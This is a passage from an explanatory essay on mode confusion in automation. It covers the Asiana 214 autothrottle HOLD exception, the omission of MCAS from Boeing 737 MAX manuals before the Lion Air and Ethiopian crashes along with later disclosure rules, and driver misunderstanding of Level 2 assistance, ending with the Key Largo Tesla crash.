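| pilots switch the flight directors | autothrottle stayed in HOLD | **no** | the same |
| airspeed falls below the approach speed | automatic "wake-up" did not operate in HOLD | **no** | autothrottle would guarantee a minimum speed |

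In HOLD the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers wherever the pilot has put them, which in this case was at idle. Boeing designed it this way so that pilots could adjust the thrust by hand without switching the autothrottle off. The wake-up feature, which normally engages the autothrottle when the aircraft gets too slow, doesn't work in HOLD. On this approach it would otherwise have engaged the autothrottle at about 124 knots.

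The flight directors are guidance bars on each pilot's display. If both had been off at the same time, with the autopilot disconnected, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the US National Transportation Safety Board, notes that some Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then one back on. The crew roughly followed this practice, but at least one flight director was always on. The 777 manuals did not mention that turning both off affects the autothrottle, so even if the practice had saved the aircraft, the crew would probably not have known why.

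The change to HOLD appeared on the FMA with the usual ten-second highlight, and none of the three pilots noticed. The pilot flying had not announced his selection of FLCH, and the instructor was busy with the flaps.

Reading the word HOLD may not have been enough. According to Lacagnina's account, the autothrottle had also been in HOLD several minutes earlier, as the aircraft descended through 6,300 feet. It was harmless then because the autopilot was controlling the speed by raising and lowering the nose. After the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, HOLD meant that no automatic system was controlling the speed. To interpret it correctly, a pilot had to know the autopilot's status and how the autopilot and autothrottle interact.

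The aircraft's behaviour didn't reveal the problem in time either. At 500 feet, where crews check whether an approach is stable, the airspeed was exactly 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly high. A pilot who glanced at the airspeed would have seen what a working autothrottle produces, but the speed was falling, the descent was too fast, and the engines were at 24 percent instead of the normal 56 percent or so. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that NTSB investigators estimated the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed and the pilot flying took at least 24. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at around 110 knots and 90 feet above the water, too late to climb away.

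The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It lists the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and says Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training made a mode error more likely by describing these systems inadequately. The pilot flying had a "faulty mental model" of the automation, and fatigue probably degraded the crew's performance. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Boeing denied its automation had contributed.

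Cox, one of the NTSB's investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing's operations manual was unclear about the HOLD exception and that Asiana's training slides left it out. The simulator session on the wake-up feature only showed it working. After the crash, all three pilots told investigators they had believed the autothrottle would engage and maintain the speed. One Asiana instructor had run into the exception himself and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying, but the airline's manuals never included it.

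Pilots at other airlines also misunderstood the exception. A member of the investigation wrote for Informa Markets that he had asked the head of 777 training at a large US airline how well pilots understood it before the crash, and was told they had not understood it at all well. Four years after the crash, he asked a United Airlines 777 captain in flight whether the autothrottle would wake up from HOLD with the thrust at idle, and the captain answered incorrectly. The NTSB had already recommended in 2014 that regulators require Boeing to develop better training on this logic.

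This was mode confusion in the strict sense, because the pilot flying believed the autothrottle was maintaining the speed when it was in HOLD. But he had first misunderstood what the autothrottle does after a pilot moves the levers by hand. Nobody recorded where the three pilots were looking, so the evidence doesn't show whether they failed to look at the FMA or looked and missed the change.

### Could the crew have monitored better?

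The pilots could have landed safely without knowing anything about HOLD if they had watched their airspeed, which is among the most basic things a pilot does. Cox finds it hard to understand why none of them acted in time. The runway was in full view, several indications showed the aircraft getting low and slow, and 28 seconds passed after the speed first dropped below 137 knots before anyone advanced the throttles.

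That is true of this flight, but it has worked poorly as general advice. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) traces official complaints about monitoring back three decades. In 1994 the NTSB attributed more than 80 percent of accidents to inadequate monitoring. The US aviation regulator raised the same concern in 1996, as did a government-industry group in 2013.

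An investigator who calls monitoring inadequate needs some idea of what adequate monitoring would have been, and nobody seems to have established that. Sarter reviewed the research and official guidance, held focus groups with aviation professionals, and found significant gaps in what is known about effective scanning, both for individual pilots and for crews. The guidance mostly describes what pilots should achieve, not how to achieve it. Investigators also know how the flight ended, so they can pick out the one annunciation that mattered. The crew had to divide their attention among all the annunciations without knowing which one would matter.

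People may also be unable to meet a demanding standard. Mumaw and Billman note that performance on a task requiring sustained attention can decline within 15 minutes. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator on Asiana 214, said that people monitor automated parameters less as their manual workload rises, and that practice and training do not easily eliminate this. The workload was rising steeply during Asiana 214's approach.

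A second pilot gives limited protection against missed mode changes. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eye movements of 17 current Boeing 737 crews and raises the possibility that what investigators call inadequate monitoring is two pilots monitoring in parallel. If both tend to look at the same instruments at the same time, both will tend to miss the same annunciation.

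Pilots can still get better at monitoring. Industry analysts who examined 18 accidents and incidents found that in every one the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path before they lost track of it, so looking clearly matters. Casner and Schooler found that pilots can keep their minds from wandering when they expect a short, important period. But pilots depend on their mental model to know when such a period is coming. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, treat monitoring as making sense of the situation rather than scanning, with the pilot's current understanding determining what to check next.

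The VNAV result supports the same conclusion. Of the 16 Boeing 747 pilots who failed, nine had already looked at the FMA, so telling pilots to look at it more often could have helped at most the other seven.

An airline could test the advice by teaching a monitoring routine to some of its crews, inserting uncommanded mode changes into ordinary simulator sessions six months later, and comparing how many changes the trained crews and the other crews catch. If the trained crews still missed a third of the changes, "inadequate monitoring" would describe normal performance.

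## Functions left out of the manual: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018, had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had removed MCAS from the crew manual, and nothing in the cockpit showed its name. The pilots of Asiana 214, by contrast, misunderstood HOLD but knew the mode existed and could have read its name on the flight mode annunciator.

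An undisclosed function is one that the operators' manuals, training and displays leave out, whether the machine is an airliner or an AI model with a hidden safeguard. The operator's mental model is then wrong because it lacks part of the machine. Closer attention to the modes would not help, because none of the modes the operator has heard of explains what the machine is doing. This differs from forgetting something the manual explains, which a refresher course might fix.

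Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, and in 2014 it showed Southwest Airlines two slides describing it, but the information did not reach Southwest's pilots. Pilots' mental models of the aircraft depend on what they themselves know, so those models could omit MCAS even though the regulator and the airline had been told about it.

### How MCAS worked

The fullest account of MCAS's origins is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It is harsh on Boeing but draws heavily on the company's own emails and design documents.

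In 2011 Boeing chose to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing). If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In one steep test turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt its resistance ease, but FAA rules require a smooth transition. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing added software.

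MCAS acted on the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabilizer, or "trim" it, so the aircraft holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface at the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer is far enough out of position, pulling the column all the way back may not raise the nose.

In the version that airlines flew, a faulty sensor could set off this loop:

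1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, an angle-of-attack sensor gives a reading that is too high.
2. MCAS turns the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees in the nose-down direction, over as long as ten seconds or so.
3. The pilot presses a thumb switch on the control column to trim the nose back up, which interrupts MCAS.
4. The pilot releases the switch, and MCAS resets. Five seconds later, if the reading is still too high, it pushes the nose down again.

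The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight. In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would not activate again. But a broken sensor can keep giving the same high reading indefinitely, so MCAS could activate repeatedly.

FAA (2020), in its review of the redesigned aircraft, explains that when a pilot trimmed for any length of time, MCAS reset. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of where it already was. If a pilot trims back 1.5 degrees after each push of 2.5, the stabilizer is 3 degrees further nose-down after three rounds than at the start. Releasing the trim switch was in effect an indirect mode change, because an input meant to undo one push also reset MCAS to push again.

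MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both G-force and angle of attack were high, a combination that airline flights hardly ever produce. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and roughly quadrupled the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Even Boeing's staff had trouble keeping track of MCAS's design. In June 2016 an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the House committee's staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Since the person who approved the design had an inaccurate mental model of it, pilots could hardly have worked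 it out in flight.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, reconstruct the flight from the crew's point of view. (This is the Degani whose cruise control caught him out on an exit ramp.)

The trouble started before MCAS activated. As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on. Seconds later, alerts showed that the captain's altitude and airspeed readings disagreed with the first officer's. On a 737, each pilot's displays get their data from separate equipment, and the crew have to work out which side is wrong. The captain called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond, and then had difficulty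 finding the written checklist. There is no evidence that they completed it.

MCAS works only with the flaps retracted. The crew retracted them, as pilots normally do after takeoff, and MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain had the flaps partly extended again and trimmed the nose back up. Barshi and colleagues believe the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed extended. But they were retracted again, and the published cockpit transcript contains no discussion of why.

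For several minutes the captain countered each nose-down push with the thumb switch and kept the aircraft flying, but he didn't mention the pushes. After 21 activations he handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little to offset them. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The captain's handling suggests that a pilot can counter a function for a while without knowing it exists, but explaining it to someone else is harder. A captain who knew about MCAS could have told the first officer to expect another push five seconds after each use of the switch, or could have left the flaps out. Stress may have mattered as much as missing knowledge. Barshi and colleagues interpret the first officer's silence and slow search for the checklist, both before MCAS activated, as likely signs of anxiety.

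### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both gave crews instructions for handling unwanted stabilizer movement, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the function in a message to airlines on 10 November.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Here too, a faulty angle-of-attack reading had triggered MCAS. Barshi and colleagues write that this crew "supposedly knew" about MCAS and had gone over the procedure for disabling it. "Supposedly" is a sensible qualifier, because pilots can receive a bulletin about a function without understanding how it behaves.

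The crew did take the central step of the procedure, which was to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor with the two cutout switches between the pilots. Pilots then have to trim by turning a wheel connected to the stabilizer by cables. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the crew used the switches and tried the wheel, but the air loads on the badly trimmed aircraft made it hard to turn. They then turned the motor back on to try to raise the nose electrically, which also allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer again.

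| | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Had Boeing sent all 737 MAX airlines a description of MCAS? | no, though it had shown Southwest two slides | yes, four months earlier |
| Times MCAS activated | more than 20 | 4 |
| Did the crew use the cutout switches? | no | yes, then restored power |
| What defeated the last attempt to recover? | too little nose-up trim after the handover | a trim wheel that was too hard to turn, then more nose-down trim |

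The comparison is weak evidence about how much disclosure helps, because the crews and conditions differed in other ways. It does show that disclosure was not enough. The Ethiopian pilots probably had a better idea of what was wrong, but by the time they acted on it, the aircraft was too far out of trim for the remedy to work easily.

### How MCAS disappeared from the manual

Airlines that already flew the previous model, the 737 NG, wanted their pilots to switch between it and the MAX with little extra training. The FAA grades such "differences training" from Level A, which may only involve reading, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Level B consists of lectures or computer lessons followed by a test. Boeing's design objective was for the MAX to need no more than Level B, which meant no simulator sessions. In a 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest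 $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably.

An indicator light was one of the first things Boeing dropped that could have told pilots about MCAS. A Boeing design memo of November 2012 included a mock-up of the light, which would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. A Boeing chief engineer later explained that the existing warning light for the speed trim system already covered this function. That system also moves the stabilizer automatically, in response to changes in speed, when a pilot is flying by hand. The proposed light would have stayed off in both crashes, because MCAS was activating when it shouldn't have. But a light labelled MCAS would have shown every pilot that something of that name existed, and the manual would probably have had to explain it.

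In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the function. According to an entry in a company database, "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" through changes to manuals and training. According to the meeting summary, if Boeing were to "emphasize MCAS is a new function", there might be "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside Boeing and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed.

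Boeing denies that it hid anything from the regulator. In a 2020 letter to the House committee, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and that the function was technically part of the speed trim system. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the information had gone to the FAA in fragments, to groups that were not in contact with one another, which made its significance hard to see.

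At 8:00 on 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved a more powerful version of MCAS. At 11:16 that morning, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to delete MCAS from the crew manual and training material. He said MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which was a fair description of the original version. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

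The manual Boeing produced for Lion Air in August 2018 left out MCAS and also described an alert that did not work on the airline's aircraft. The alert was meant to come on when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. It did not work on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet because the software made it depend on an optional display. By the time Boeing produced the manual, it had known about the problem for a year.

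### The case for leaving it out

Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training explains why it wanted MCAS out of the manual, but a company can have a commercial motive and still be right. Its safety argument had four premises:

- If MCAS activates by mistake, the fault looks to pilots like a runaway stabilizer, in which the motor suddenly drives the stabilizer towards its limit. Pilots already train for this.
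- Pilots will recognise the fault and respond in about four seconds.
- The existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer works whatever the cause.
- Details that pilots don't need make a manual worse.

If all of this is true, pilots don't need to know about MCAS. Similarly, a driver whose brake warning light comes on doesn't need to know which fault caused it if the right response is always to stop. The argument also fits the idea, central to Rushby's comparisons of machines with mental models, that a good mental model leaves out whatever the operator doesn't need for predicting the machine's behavior.

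MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again after a pause, whereas a runaway stabilizer motor keeps going. 737 pilots are also used to seeing the stabilizer move by itself, because speed trim routinely moves it. Indonesian investigators thought a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim. A failed angle-of-attack sensor also set off the stick shaker and several alerts that seem unrelated to the stabilizer, whereas a simple runaway does not set these off.

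MCAS also changed how the aircraft responded when the pilot pulled back on the column. A switch under the cockpit floor normally cuts off the electric trim if the pilot moves the column against it, so pulling back stops a nose-down runaway caused by the autopilot. Barshi and colleagues point out that Boeing had to disable this switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back could therefore either stop the nose-down trim or leave it running, and the pilot had no way of knowing which to expect.

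They classify this as a mode error because the pilot cannot tell what state the system is in. That is a reasonable description of the design, but the Lion Air crew could not even have asked themselves whether MCAS was active, because the manual left it out. Comparing the two state machines on a single input, pulling back on the column, would have exposed the conflict. Barshi and colleagues recommend this kind of check during design.

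Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond in four seconds. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance, and its analysis of accidents suggested that pilots may take much longer.

Boeing had contrary evidence from 2012, when two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer in a simulator during a steep turn. One, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic", which in certification means an expected loss of life, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Six internal Boeing documents repeated this result between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that anyone had passed it on to the FAA, and no specific rule required Boeing to do so.

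Two pilots are far too few to show how often crews would respond slowly. Airline pilots surprised just after takeoff would probably do worse, though, because these two were professional test pilots taking part in an assessment, and the tests did not reproduce the combination of alerts that a failed sensor would cause. An engineer had asked in 2012 whether pilots would respond quickly enough given "training/knowledge" of the system, and in later documents Boeing based its more favourable rating on crews being trained to recognise the runaway. All 737 pilots have that training, but it covers the ordinary kind of runaway, and MCAS did not behave like one.

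The estimate determined which safeguards the design needed. Aviation Week reports that certain failures are classed as catastrophic and require specific protections if pilots take at least ten seconds to counter them. The four-second estimate helped put an MCAS fault in the less severe "major" category. Boeing did not repeat the safety assessments after it made MCAS more powerful.

Boeing's case is strongest on whether the existing procedure was enough. On the flight before the accident, the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault, and a different crew who had never heard of MCAS eventually used the cutout switches and landed safely. On the accident flight, the captain also controlled the aircraft for several minutes with the thumb switch alone.

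But the procedure depended on the crew using it early. Investigators who tried MCAS in a simulator found that after two uncorrected activations, the column became too heavy to move. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches and then could not turn the trim wheel. The NTSB found that the crews of all three flights had responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had considered repeated activation of MCAS. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that MCAS kept undoing his trim, and an engineer asked whether this was a safety problem. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could end up badly out of trim. Both aircraft were later lost in more or less this way. Two days after the exchange, participants in a meeting concluded that a false reading gave no reason to redesign MCAS, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to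 it. They apparently considered those alarms helpful, but in the accidents the alarms made it harder to see what was wrong.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly, not to teach them system details. This is right as a general rule, since a manual that described every line of software would be useless. But knowing about MCAS would have changed what a pilot expected to happen after pulling back on the column, retracting the flaps or releasing the trim switch, and a few sentences could have covered all three. The notes from the 2013 meeting mention cost, certification and training, but not the risk of overloading pilots with detail.

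Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, relayed a further objection from pilots at the committee's hearing a year after the first crash (*The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Boeing was relying on pilots as the backup if MCAS went wrong, and they asked how they could be the backup for something they had never heard of. Leaving out a function is easier to defend when the design can cope with its failure without the pilots' help.

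The argument was more convincing for the original MCAS, which moved the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees in conditions that airline pilots almost never meet. Boeing needed to recheck every premise once it had changed the function. Instead, on the day of the change, it obtained permission to delete MCAS from the manual.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA published its conclusions in November 2020, after more than 60,000 hours of work. Boeing had to change the software, the procedures and the training. The table compares the original and revised versions of MCAS with an earlier one that Boeing built for the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker.

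| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | at least two | one | two |
| Pushes during one high reading | one | repeated, after each use of the trim switch | one |
| Power to push the nose down | limited | up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no overall limit | stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft |

On the tanker, a pilot could also switch MCAS off by pulling back on the control column. So Boeing already had a design with most of the protections the MAX lacked.

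The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. It did not replace the four-second estimate with a longer one. The review had found another fault, extremely unlikely and unrelated to the angle-of-attack sensors, that also needed a prompt response from the pilot. Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts down bad stabilizer commands from the flight control computers.

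Boeing also made the sensor disagreement alert work on every MAX and revised or added eight procedures for abnormal situations. In January 2020, after years of trying to avoid simulator training, Boeing recommended it for all MAX pilots. A company engineer had already told Congress that pilots wanted more information and that Boeing would add it to the manuals.

### Disclosure rules since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to the FAA's summary, section 105 requires companies that hold or seek approval for a large airliner design to submit certain safety information and keep it up to date. The Act covers systems that act on the flight controls without a command from the crew, a description that fits MCAS. It also directs the FAA to ensure that flight manuals describe such systems and explain what to do when they go wrong.

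The requirement to keep information up to date most directly addresses what happened on 30 March 2016, when an FAA official approved a deletion based on an outdated description. The requirement for an entry in the manual addresses what pilots are told. Neither requirement guarantees that the description will be clear or that pilots will remember it.

The detailed rules have taken longer. The FAA issued an interim policy on these disclosures in November 2023, and its *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed a permanent regulation in January 2024. Broderick's *New FAA Policy Would Mandate 'Safety Critical' Changes As 'Major'* describes a draft policy that would treat any safety-critical change to an existing design as major. Such a policy would make it much harder to present a function like MCAS as a small addition to speed trim. Separately, FAA (2024) standardised the safety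 assessments that manufacturers must carry out for aircraft systems, including flight controls, with effect from September 2024.

Assumptions about pilot response times have changed even more slowly. According to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, the FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether the FAA met that target or whether the disclosure proposal has become a final rule.

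Better guidance will also need to specify which pilots' reactions to measure. Boeing's 2012 trial used the company's own test pilots, and even then one reacted too slowly. GAMA (2023), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's review of the recommendations that followed the crashes, lists pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among its main topics. The association's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) covers when to use test pilots in such evaluations and what would count as a representative crew.

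## Not knowing who is driving: Level 2 driver assistance

Unlike the pilots of Lion Air 610, who had never heard of MCAS, most drivers with steering assistance know that their car has it, but they may not know whether it is steering at a given moment. Level 2 driver assistance controls steering and speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The name comes from a scale by the engineering organisation SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away until it prompts them to take over.

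In a Level 2 car, control of the wheel and pedals can pass between the driver and the system many times in one trip, but the driver is always responsible for watching the road. A driver can be wrong about who has control, which is mode confusion, or about who is watching the road.

### Who steers and who brakes

Names and symbols differ between manufacturers, but most Level 2 cars have roughly these states:

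| State | Who steers? | Who controls speed and brakes? | What the driver typically sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | driver | driver | no assistance symbol |
| Standby | driver | driver | a grey symbol: assistance is available |
| Speed control only | driver | car | a cruise control symbol and the set speed |
| Speed and steering | car, with the driver's hands on the wheel | car | a lit steering symbol, and a warning if the hands come off |
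| Hands-free (some cars) | car | car | a separate hands-free symbol, and a warning if the eyes leave the road |
| Driver override | depends on the car and on what the driver did | depends on the car and on what the driver did | often the same symbols as before |
| Handover | passes from car to driver | passes from car to driver | a message, usually with a sound |

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes one such system, Ford's BlueCruise. Its hands-required mode works on most roads with clear lane markings, at up to 113 mph. Its hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, and relies on a camera to check where the driver is looking. Each mode has its own symbol on the instrument panel. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, BlueCruise switches to hands-required mode. This is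 an indirect mode change, because a driver who only wanted to go faster now also has to hold the wheel.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, brakes hard when a collision seems imminent. In the Ford it is on whenever the car starts, but the driver can switch it off and still use BlueCruise.

### Losing half of the assistance

Much of the confusion arises because steering and speed control can stop separately. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, tested drivers in a Volvo whose steering support depended on lane markings. When the car could not detect the markings, it stopped steering but kept controlling its speed.

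A silent disengagement occurs when an assistance function stops or pauses with no signal, or with one the driver is unlikely to notice, such as a small symbol turning grey. This can easily happen when the system loses the lane markings. The car still holds its speed and its distance from the car in front, so it feels much as it did before. On a straight road, nothing seems wrong until the car drifts. At 70 mph, a car angled one degree from its lane crosses the line in less than two seconds.

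Turning the steering wheel can have a similar effect. Suppose a driver steers around a piece of tyre on the road, straightens up and relaxes their grip. In some cars the steering support then comes back, but in others the swerve has cancelled it while the cruise control still holds the car at 70 mph.

Pressing the accelerator can prevent the car from braking automatically. Adaptive cruise control normally slows the car when it catches up with a slower one, but not while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Pressing the pedal can also override automatic emergency braking. Ford's data recorder, for example, logs whether the driver has overridden it with the accelerator or the steering wheel. The override is sensible when the driver is accelerating out of danger, but a foot resting on the pedal while the driver reaches for something can have the same effect.

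How long the driver presses the accelerator may also matter. In the Volvo, a short press only interrupted the assistance, while a long one switched it off. Asaf Degani lost control on an exit ramp because he had forgotten that his cruise control would resume. A driver of this Volvo could make the opposite mistake and expect the assistance to resume after a long press had switched it off.

### What drivers expect to happen

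Drivers cannot work these rules out from general experience, because the rules differ between manufacturers. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 people online about who would mainly be doing each part of the driving after the driver of a Level 2 car braked, steered or pressed the accelerator. Most respondents lived in the United States or Britain, and 229 had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The researchers also checked owner's manuals to find out how cars from nine brands respond to these actions.

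| What the driver does | Respondents who thought the driver then steers | Respondents who thought the driver then controls speed | What the nine cars do |
|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | 77% | 87% | all switch off cruise control; some also switch off steering support |
| turns the wheel | 94% | 46% | five switch off steering support; none switches off cruise control |
| presses the accelerator | 44% | 86% | about half leave cruise control on |

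Respondents split almost evenly on who controls the speed after the driver turns the wheel, yet fewer than 3% of all answers in the survey were "I don't know". They seem to have had definite but conflicting expectations, so whichever behavior a manufacturer chooses in this case will surprise about half of them.

Some of these mistakes are more dangerous than others. About one in eight respondents thought the car would still control its speed after the driver had braked, which none of the nine cars does. A driver who believes this may wait for the car to slow down behind a lorry until it is too late to brake gently. Drivers who wrongly think they control the speed will usually find out when they lift their foot and the car doesn't slow down. This is alarming on an exit ramp but often harmless elsewhere.

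The survey is imperfect evidence of confusion on the road, because respondents were imagining a generic car and many had never used the systems. The question of who is "mainly" steering is also ambiguous. Many lane-keeping systems only nudge the wheel while the driver does most of the steering, so someone who answered "the driver" may have been describing such a system correctly.

### Whether drivers can tell from the display

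In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested whether people understood the driver-assistance displays in a Mercedes-Benz E-Class. It gave half of its 80 volunteers a brief introduction to the symbols, then showed all of them videos filmed from the driver's seat. Most volunteers could tell when the cruise control had adjusted the speed or detected a car ahead. But most of those without the introduction struggled to recognise that the steering support was inactive, and even those who had received it often could not explain why. The volunteers only had to watch, whereas drivers in traffic would have less time to look at the symbols but could also feel what the car was doing.

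In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, Wilson and colleagues (2020) observed 21 people driving a Level 2 car on a public highway in normal traffic. Some thought the car was in its automated mode when they were responsible for the controls. According to Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, drivers in that study often noticed from a change in speed, not from the display, that the cruise control had switched on or off. Some realised it was off only when the car failed to slow down. Airline crews also usually discover a mode change from what the aircraft does, but a driver behind a braking car has far less time to recover.

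Drivers in Wilson's study missed an accidental deactivation even though the car signalled it with both a visual cue and a sound. The accidental deactivations happened early in the trials, so practice probably makes them rarer.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson ran a road study near Gothenburg in September 2022 with researchers from Chalmers and Delft universities of technology. Sixteen people who were used to adaptive cruise control each drove for about 45 minutes on a highway with an 80 km/h limit. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. In Level 3, a driver hidden in the back seat drove the car without the participants' knowledge. Each participant used two interfaces, one with minimal information and one redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer.

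| What drivers did | Cases with the minimal interface | Cases with the redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 4 | 7 |
| kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 7 | 5 |
| were unsure of the mode after a request to take over | 0 | 3 |
| switched Level 2 off by accident | 4 | 2 |
| tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 16 | 3 |

The most worrying error was taking both hands off the wheel in Level 2, which five of the 16 drivers did in a total of 11 cases. In two of these, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if the driver was testing the car. In the other nine, the drivers may have thought they were in Level 3, or may not have understood what Level 2 required. All of them had heard an explanation before setting off.

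Three drivers were unsure which mode they were in after a request to take over. Two of them had expected the car to return from Level 3 to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it returned to manual driving. A driver with that expectation could let go of the wheel when the car was not steering. All three cases happened at the driver's first such request, which suggests that people quickly learn which mode follows a request after experiencing one.

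Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analysed the same drives further in *Mind Over Matter* and counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight drivers, 10 with the minimal interface and 15 with the redesigned one. They traced 24 of the 25 to misunderstandings of what each system was for. They conclude that drivers bring expectations from their own cars, the media and the law, and that a better interface alone will not correct these expectations.

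I think the conclusion is right, but the count is probably too high for mode confusion in the strict sense. It includes people who kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, some of whom may have known which mode they were in. One driver said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time," which is a fairly cautious belief about the law. The higher count for the redesigned interface does not show that the redesign made things worse, because the sample was small, individual drivers repeated their errors, and the researchers did not set out to compare the two designs.

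### Key Largo: a foot on the accelerator

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

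McGee's foot was on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that this had overridden Autopilot. McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much and had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

That belief was wrong, but McGee's testimony fits more than one explanation of the mistake. He may have thought the cruise control was still braking for obstacles, not realising that the pedal had suspended this, which would be mode confusion. Or he may have given no thought to the cruise control and assumed that emergency braking would step in whatever he did, which would be a mistake about the car's abilities. The testimony also fits plain overreliance, since he stopped watching the road at 62 mph.

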